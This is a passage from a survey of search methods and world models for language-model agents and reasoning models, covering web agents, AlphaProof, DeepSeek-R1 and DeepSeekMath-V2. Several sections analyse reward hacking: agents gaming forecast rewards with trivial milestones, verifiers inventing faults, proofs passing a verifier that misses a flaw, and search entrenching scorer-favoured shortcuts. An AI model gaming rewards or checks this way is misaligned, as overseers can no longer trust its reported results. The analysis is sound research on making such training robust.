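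An agent can also search the live site instead of simulating it. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh et al., 2024), an agent tried several actions and went back when a branch looked poor. The search went up to five actions deep, with up to five branches at each page, and scored each state by averaging 20 judgements from a language model. Because the search used real pages, it had no errors from predicting them, but its scores could still be wrong.

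Gu and colleagues compared these approaches on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, and on two benchmarks that use real sites. The reactive agent in the table acts on the current page without looking ahead.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
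| WebDreamer, predictions by Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search on the site | 26.2% | – | – |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer with GPT-4o solved about 14 more tasks than the reactive agent and six fewer than tree search. Prediction errors may not account for all of the difference from tree search, because tree search also looked further ahead.

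Replacing only the world model gives better evidence that predictions matter. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained further on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. Predictions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B gave no improvement over the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks, but WebDreamer did almost as well with Dreamer-7B as with GPT-4o. The RAP experiments lacked this kind of comparison. However, these three benchmarks are small, and some of the differences amount to only a few tasks.

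Prediction was also much faster than visiting pages. On the shopping tasks, the reactive agent took 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. Chae and colleagues report that their agent was 5.3 times as fast as tree search and cost 6.8 times less. They list GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena, a related set of 812 tasks, as 15.0% without tree search and 19.2% with it.

Most of the delay in tree search came from extra actions and backtracking. To return to an earlier page, the search reset the copied website and repeated the actions that had led there. Nobody can reset a real shop after placing an order, which is why Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on the other two benchmarks. A world model removes the need to backtrack, but the agent may still make an irreversible mistake if the model predicts that a button opens a review page when the button actually completes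 the purchase.

### World models written as programs

One remedy is to have a language model write the simulator as a program instead of predicting every state itself. The program gives the same result each time, and researchers can inspect, test and correct it. Li and colleagues cite a system that turned written game rules into Python code, searched moves with MCTS, and matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the tested games.

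Program-based simulators are most useful when the rules are fixed and can be written in code. But their consistency is a drawback when they contain errors. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that an imperfect deterministic simulator is easy to exploit, since a mistake that helps a plan once will help it every time. Tests against the real environment are therefore essential.

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests into a system for Atari games. A language model receives selected examples of how the game changed after each action, along with a file describing the objects, controls and fixed layout. It writes several candidate simulators in Python, and the system keeps the one that best predicts the results of recorded moves the model has not seen. A second language model then plays the real game using the chosen simulator's predictions.

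Dong and colleagues checked those predictions by copying the current state of the real game and holding each possible action for a fixed number of frames, usually eight, in both the game and the simulator. A prediction counted as correct if the player ended up at exactly the same position in both. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult maze game, the simulator correctly predicted the results of 48.7% of the chosen actions, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier system. The agent completed five of eight subgoals.

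More than half of the predictions were still wrong by this strict standard. If the agent had to rely on ten consecutive predictions, all ten would be right less than 0.1% of the time. The agent could still make progress because it observed the real game after each action or short group of actions, so errors had little time to build up. A subgoal counted only when it happened in the real game. After a failure, the system returned to the last confirmed checkpoint, which is possible in an emulator but not in many real tasks.

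The comparison with PoE-World also has limits. PoE-World's own planner was too slow to finish, so Dong and colleagues tested its predictions with their planner. On *Alien*, PoE-World was more accurate in games played at random. The results for different systems came from separate games, so they don't establish how much of the progress came from better predictions.

### Calling the language model only for unknown actions

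A layered world model uses the most reliable source available for each prediction. *GATS* has three layers. The first applies exact rules for known actions. If there is no rule, the second looks up the action's most frequent effect in past records. The third queries a language model only if the first two fail, and the system saves the answer for later use.

Each prediction has a confidence p, and the search gives its result the value

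v = p · V − λ(1 − p),

where V is higher for states closer to the goal and λ penalises uncertainty. *GATS* sets V to 10/(d + 1) for a state d steps from the goal and gives every language-model prediction a confidence of 0.5. With λ = 1, an action that exact rules say will leave the goal three steps away has a value of 2.5. If the language model predicts that another action will leave it just one step away, that action's value is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5, or 2.0. The search prefers the more reliable prediction, even though the other looks better.

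The second layer's confidence estimates are crude because they reach 1 after ten observations, however much the results varied. If an action succeeded six times and failed four, the system would predict success with complete confidence. The experiments didn't test this weakness, because exact rules answered every query during planning. When the first layer was missing, the records still covered all the actions. *GATS* projects that about 10% of queries would need the language model in open-ended use.

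In *Lookahead-R*, Wu, Guo and Li (2026) trained a language model to predict the response, delay, risk of failure and usefulness of each possible call to an online tool. A tree search then uses these predictions to penalise risky and slow calls without making any of them. On the hardest part of a standard test, Lookahead-R scored 91.40% for ranking suitable tools near the top, compared with 90.16% for the best competing method. That score measures the choice of tools, so it tests the predictions only indirectly.

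### Training on summaries of consequences

A model can learn to summarise a plan's outcome instead of predicting every intermediate state. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to write a short forecast and an estimated chance of success before it acts. The forecast doesn't provide a full state that a search program could expand.

In one study, fine-tuning on examples of forecasts taught the agent what a forecast looks like without making its forecasts accurate, a problem the researchers call the format-capability gap. To address it, they first train the agent on a large set of recorded tasks. At selected points in each recording, a language model inserts a summary of what happened later and an estimate of the chance of success. The agent learns to predict these summaries from the earlier steps alone. A second training stage teaches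 it when and how to write them.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewards forecasts that come true. The agent lists expected milestones, and a program checks whether they appear in the steps that follow. For its stated chance of success q, the agent receives

I − (q − I)²,

where I is 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. For a given true chance of success, the average reward is highest when q equals that chance, so neither overconfidence nor excessive caution pays.

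Zhang and colleagues report that the full method consistently beat other training methods on search and mathematics tasks. An agent could still game the rewards by listing milestones it is certain to reach, such as running a search, or by taking an unnecessary step just to make its forecast come true. The agent's stated confidence also serves as a reward for its actions, so if that confidence becomes inaccurate, the reward does too.

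## What builders of large systems report

A few developers of large systems have reported which of these methods they kept and which they dropped. They work at a larger scale than experiments with small open models, but their papers usually describe a whole system and seldom show how much of its success came from search.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 left out step scores and tree search

The best-known negative report comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs and MCTS among the "unsuccessful attempts" the company made while training a model to reason at length.

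The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives three reasons against process reward models (PRMs). First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels cost too much at scale. Third, using a learned PRM to supply the reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the developer has to keep retraining the PRM.

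The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search. They prompted the language model to tag its reasoning steps and searched over those steps with a pretrained value model. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle. A chess position usually allows a few dozen moves, but a text can continue in vastly more ways, so they limited how far the search could extend each node. This limit could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model guides every step of the search, and they found it hard to train one good enough for each cycle to bring further improvement.

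Both failures concern training. The same appendix describes PRMs as good at ranking finished answers and useful in guided search, and MCTS as able to improve answers when it has a pretrained value model. It gives no figures for either attempt. "Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim, since Juneja and colleagues trained a much smaller model against PRMs and its accuracy rose.

DeepSeek instead rewarded answers that a program could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the program compared the final answer with the key or ran the code against tests. A second reward, with the same weight, covered the format. Each solution then received an advantage,

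A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

and training made solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose all 16 follow the format, so that they differ only in correctness. If four of them are right, with accuracy rewards of 1 and 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds now and then.

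DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. When training the final R1, DeepSeek did use learned reward models for requests that no program can check, such as creative writing. It limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the researchers found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

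### Trying and abandoning ideas in one chain of thought

As training went on, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. In one published example, it squares both sides of an equation, works towards a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait", and restarts the derivation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the result as "in-context search".

A model's reasoning can reasonably be called a search because the model proposes an approach, judges it and moves to another, as a tree search does. Unlike independent samples, each new attempt can use what the failed ones revealed. DeepSeek's researchers report that a majority vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME 2024, while a single answer from R1 averaged 79.8%. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than how they search, so the gap doesn't show how much backtracking helps.

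The argument against treating a chain of thought as search is that nothing keeps track of the alternatives. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores its branches with their scores and visit counts, and uses these to decide when to return to neglected branches. A chain of thought has only its own text, where abandoned attempts remain and may influence later steps. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a task in which they combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance, but it tried more new combinations that failed than humans or OpenAI's o1 did, and no more that succeeded.

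The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a more modest account of R1's training in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He argues that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 or so most probable answers, training moves it to the top. On this view, the selection happens during training, and the long chain of thought need not be a search. Both accounts could be partly true. One way to test between them is to check whether the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in a very large number of samples.

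This process uses no outside score while the model is answering, so there is no reward model to exploit. The model's own judgement of when it has finished replaces that score, and this judgement can be wrong.

Parallel sampling still helps such a model. Majority voting raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and pass@64 was 90.0%. The test has 30 problems, so the vote solved 26, and a perfect verifier choosing among the 64 samples would have solved only one more.

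### AlphaProof: tree search with an exact checker

Tree search has worked at large scale where a program can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean. A state is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and an action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Lean computes the next state exactly, so AlphaProof has a world model without prediction errors, at least within formal mathematics.

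A network of 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proving, the goal takes the value of the part that needs the most tactics. A split into parts that take 3 and 7 more tactics is worth −7, while a split into 5 and 5 is worth −5, although both take 10 in total. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

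Most of the difficulties that DeepSeek reported are much smaller in this setting:

| Difficulty for DeepSeek-R1 | AlphaProof's situation |
|---|---|
| Defining a step | A step is one Lean tactic |
| Judging whether a step is correct | Lean runs the tactic and rejects it if it is invalid |
| Reward hacking | Lean's kernel, its small trusted core, checks the finished proof |
| Too many possible continuations | The network samples some tactics, and more along important paths |
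| Training a value model | Lean-verified proofs and disproofs supply the examples |

A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, to give AlphaProof enough problems for training. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from its successes. This took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

More search then steadily produced more proofs. The last two rows add test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof generates variants of the target problem and trains on them before trying the original problem again.

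| Compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Solve rates rise with compute on problem sets from both the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, without the late decline that best-of-N often shows with a learned scorer. Once Lean accepts a proof, further search can't replace it with a false one that scores higher.

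Errors in the learned value can still waste search effort. If a promising state gets a very low value, the search may run out of time before returning to it. The search then misses a proof rather than accepting a wrong one, but the loss can be large. The fully trained network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. So even with a perfect checker, better guidance could matter more than a bigger tree. The main results compare different amounts of search, but don't compare search with sampling whole proofs from the same network.

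Exact checking also doesn't verify that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Suppose a translation accidentally assumes that x is at least 5 and at most −5. Any conclusion follows from this contradiction, so Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. The reward for short proofs would favour this shortcut, and a more extensive search would be more likely to find it. A bad translation does little harm in training because it is still a valid exercise, but it matters when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

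For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each, but failed on both combinatorics problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, equal to a silver medal. *Reasoning · Reinforcement Learning · Data*, a collection of paper summaries, puts the automatic translator's success rate at 60% on representative IMO problems. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would translate five such problems correctly on the first try about 8% of the time.

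### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the verifier

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. Rewards for correct final answers don't help much either, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) returned to a learned verifier for these proofs, less than a year after DeepSeek's report on R1.

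Experts graded a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give one of these grades. If it gave grade s′ and the experts had given s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults it lists. Shao and colleagues fixed this with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed faults are real and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier's score was also part of the reward.

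The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy of its self-assessment. When the format is right and the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the self-assessment's list of faults, the extreme cases are:

| Proof | Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
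| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The model earns more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, as long as the verifier detects the flaw. In the last row, the model gets full reward for a false proof and for calling it correct. The meta-verifier was designed to catch invented faults, so it is less useful against missed ones. To catch missed faults, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported faults, and retrained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human graders entirely.

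For the hardest problems, the final model ran a large search. It started with 64 proofs and 64 verifier reports on each. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its reports, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

A search that tries many proofs can return a false one even if each proof must pass 64 checks. If the verifier detects a certain flaw in 10% of its checks, and the checks are independent, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 about once in 850 attempts. The search can write up to 8,192 revised proofs, and if they all had such a flaw, at least one would almost certainly pass. If the verifier detected the flaw in 20% of checks instead, only about one such search in 200 would return a false proof. Adding more checks doesn't help with a flaw the verifier never detects.

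Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. So on these 24 problems, a heavy search against a learned verifier mostly found correct proofs rather than flawed ones that the verifier wrongly accepted. Shao and colleagues report the contest results only for the full search, so how much the search contributed is unknown. Their comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems used their own verifier as the judge, which may favour a model trained to satisfy it.

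### Training on what a search found

DeepSeek's abandoned MCTS cycle belongs to a family of methods that use search to produce training data. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* places rStar-Math (Guan and colleagues, 2025) in this family. Developers use tree search to find good reasoning traces, train the policy or the reward model on them, and use the improved models in the next search. If this works, the model eventually needs less search to perform as well.

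Training a model on the solutions that search selects can also make a scorer's error permanent. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions use a shortcut that the scorer overrates, and the search returns the highest-scoring of eight solutions. It returns a shortcut whenever the sample contains one, which is 57% of the time. If the developers then train the model to reproduce the selected solutions exactly, 57% of its new solutions use the shortcut. After a second round, the figure is 99.9%. The model now takes the shortcut even without search, and replacing the scorer helps little because there are almost no other solutions to choose from. Real training reproduces its data less exactly, but the shortcut still becomes more common. Checking final answers removes only the shortcuts that lead to wrong answers.

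Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, avoid a learned scorer. Their search writes several complete solutions, finds the tokens where the model was least certain, and branches there to write new endings. An answer key marks the results. The value V of a step is the share of solutions through it that end correctly, and its reward is

R = [ (V − V_root) + (V − V_parent) ] / √n,

where V_root is the share of all solutions that are correct, V_parent is the value of the previous step, and n is the number of solutions that pass through the step. If V is 1.0, V_root is 0.4, V_parent is 0.5 and n is 2, the reward is 0.78.

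With about 78,000 tokens per problem, this search had a pass rate of 71.0% on 500 olympiad-level problems, compared with 67.4% for 64 independent samples, which used slightly more tokens. Ordinary MCTS did worse than independent sampling. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on the tree's solutions raised its average over six tests to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for training on independent samples.

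That comparison gave both methods a similar number of generated tokens, but the tree's branches share their openings, so it produced 30 solutions per question while plain sampling produced 16. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30, the average fell to about 41.3%, no better than plain sampling. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from getting more training examples for roughly the same number of tokens. Generating the tree also took about twice as long, because current software isn't built for branching.

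Hou and colleagues call their step rewards inherently resistant to reward hacking. They use no reward model that could be exploited, and the values come from the current model's own solutions, so they don't go out of date. But a wrong step still earns credit if the solutions that follow it reach the right answer.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the fullest recent account of a search built on commercial models. It describes a solver for a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two guesses to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

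Land's system collects up to 29 solutions from models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, produced by reasoning in text, working from images or writing code. If the early answers agree, it stops. Otherwise, three judge models each evaluate all the solutions together, including the reasoning, and select a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

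ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. That was the highest score on its leaderboard when Land wrote, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. On the 120 public puzzles, the judges solved seven more test cases than a majority vote over the same solutions, for 13% of the total cost. Even if each test case were a whole puzzle, seven would add less than 6 percentage points, so most of the lead probably came from generating many varied solutions with several models. Land also found that asking models to refine earlier solutions made them more alike and lowered the score. On one puzzle, all 29 candidates were wrong, so the judges had no correct solution to choose.

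Some developers search over programs, which they can score by running them. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as one such system, which keeps an archive of programs and uses a frozen language model to rewrite the promising ones. The paper's own system, Guidance-TTT, adds training during the search. A small model suggests a change to an archived program, a large frozen model writes the new code, and the resulting score is used to update only the small model. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, Guidance-TTT filled 91.89% of the space, compared with 89.40% for the best earlier system.

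Running a program measures its performance exactly, but only on the cases the developers chose. Jiang and colleagues tested solvers for a statistical problem on 15 additional cases. Their solver passed all 15, and one from an earlier search system passed 13.

These papers leave commercial products largely unexplained. According to Lambert, techniques related to best-of-N often run behind "Pro" tiers, but no vendor explains, for any system described here, how many answers such a tier samples, what scores them or how it chooses among them. This affects Land's comparison too, because if GPT-5.2 Pro already selects among several hidden attempts, its 54.2% is not the score of a single chain of thought, and Land's system adds a second layer of search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* calls for a standard way to report the compute behind such results, which would require vendors to disclose how these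 products get from prompt to answer.
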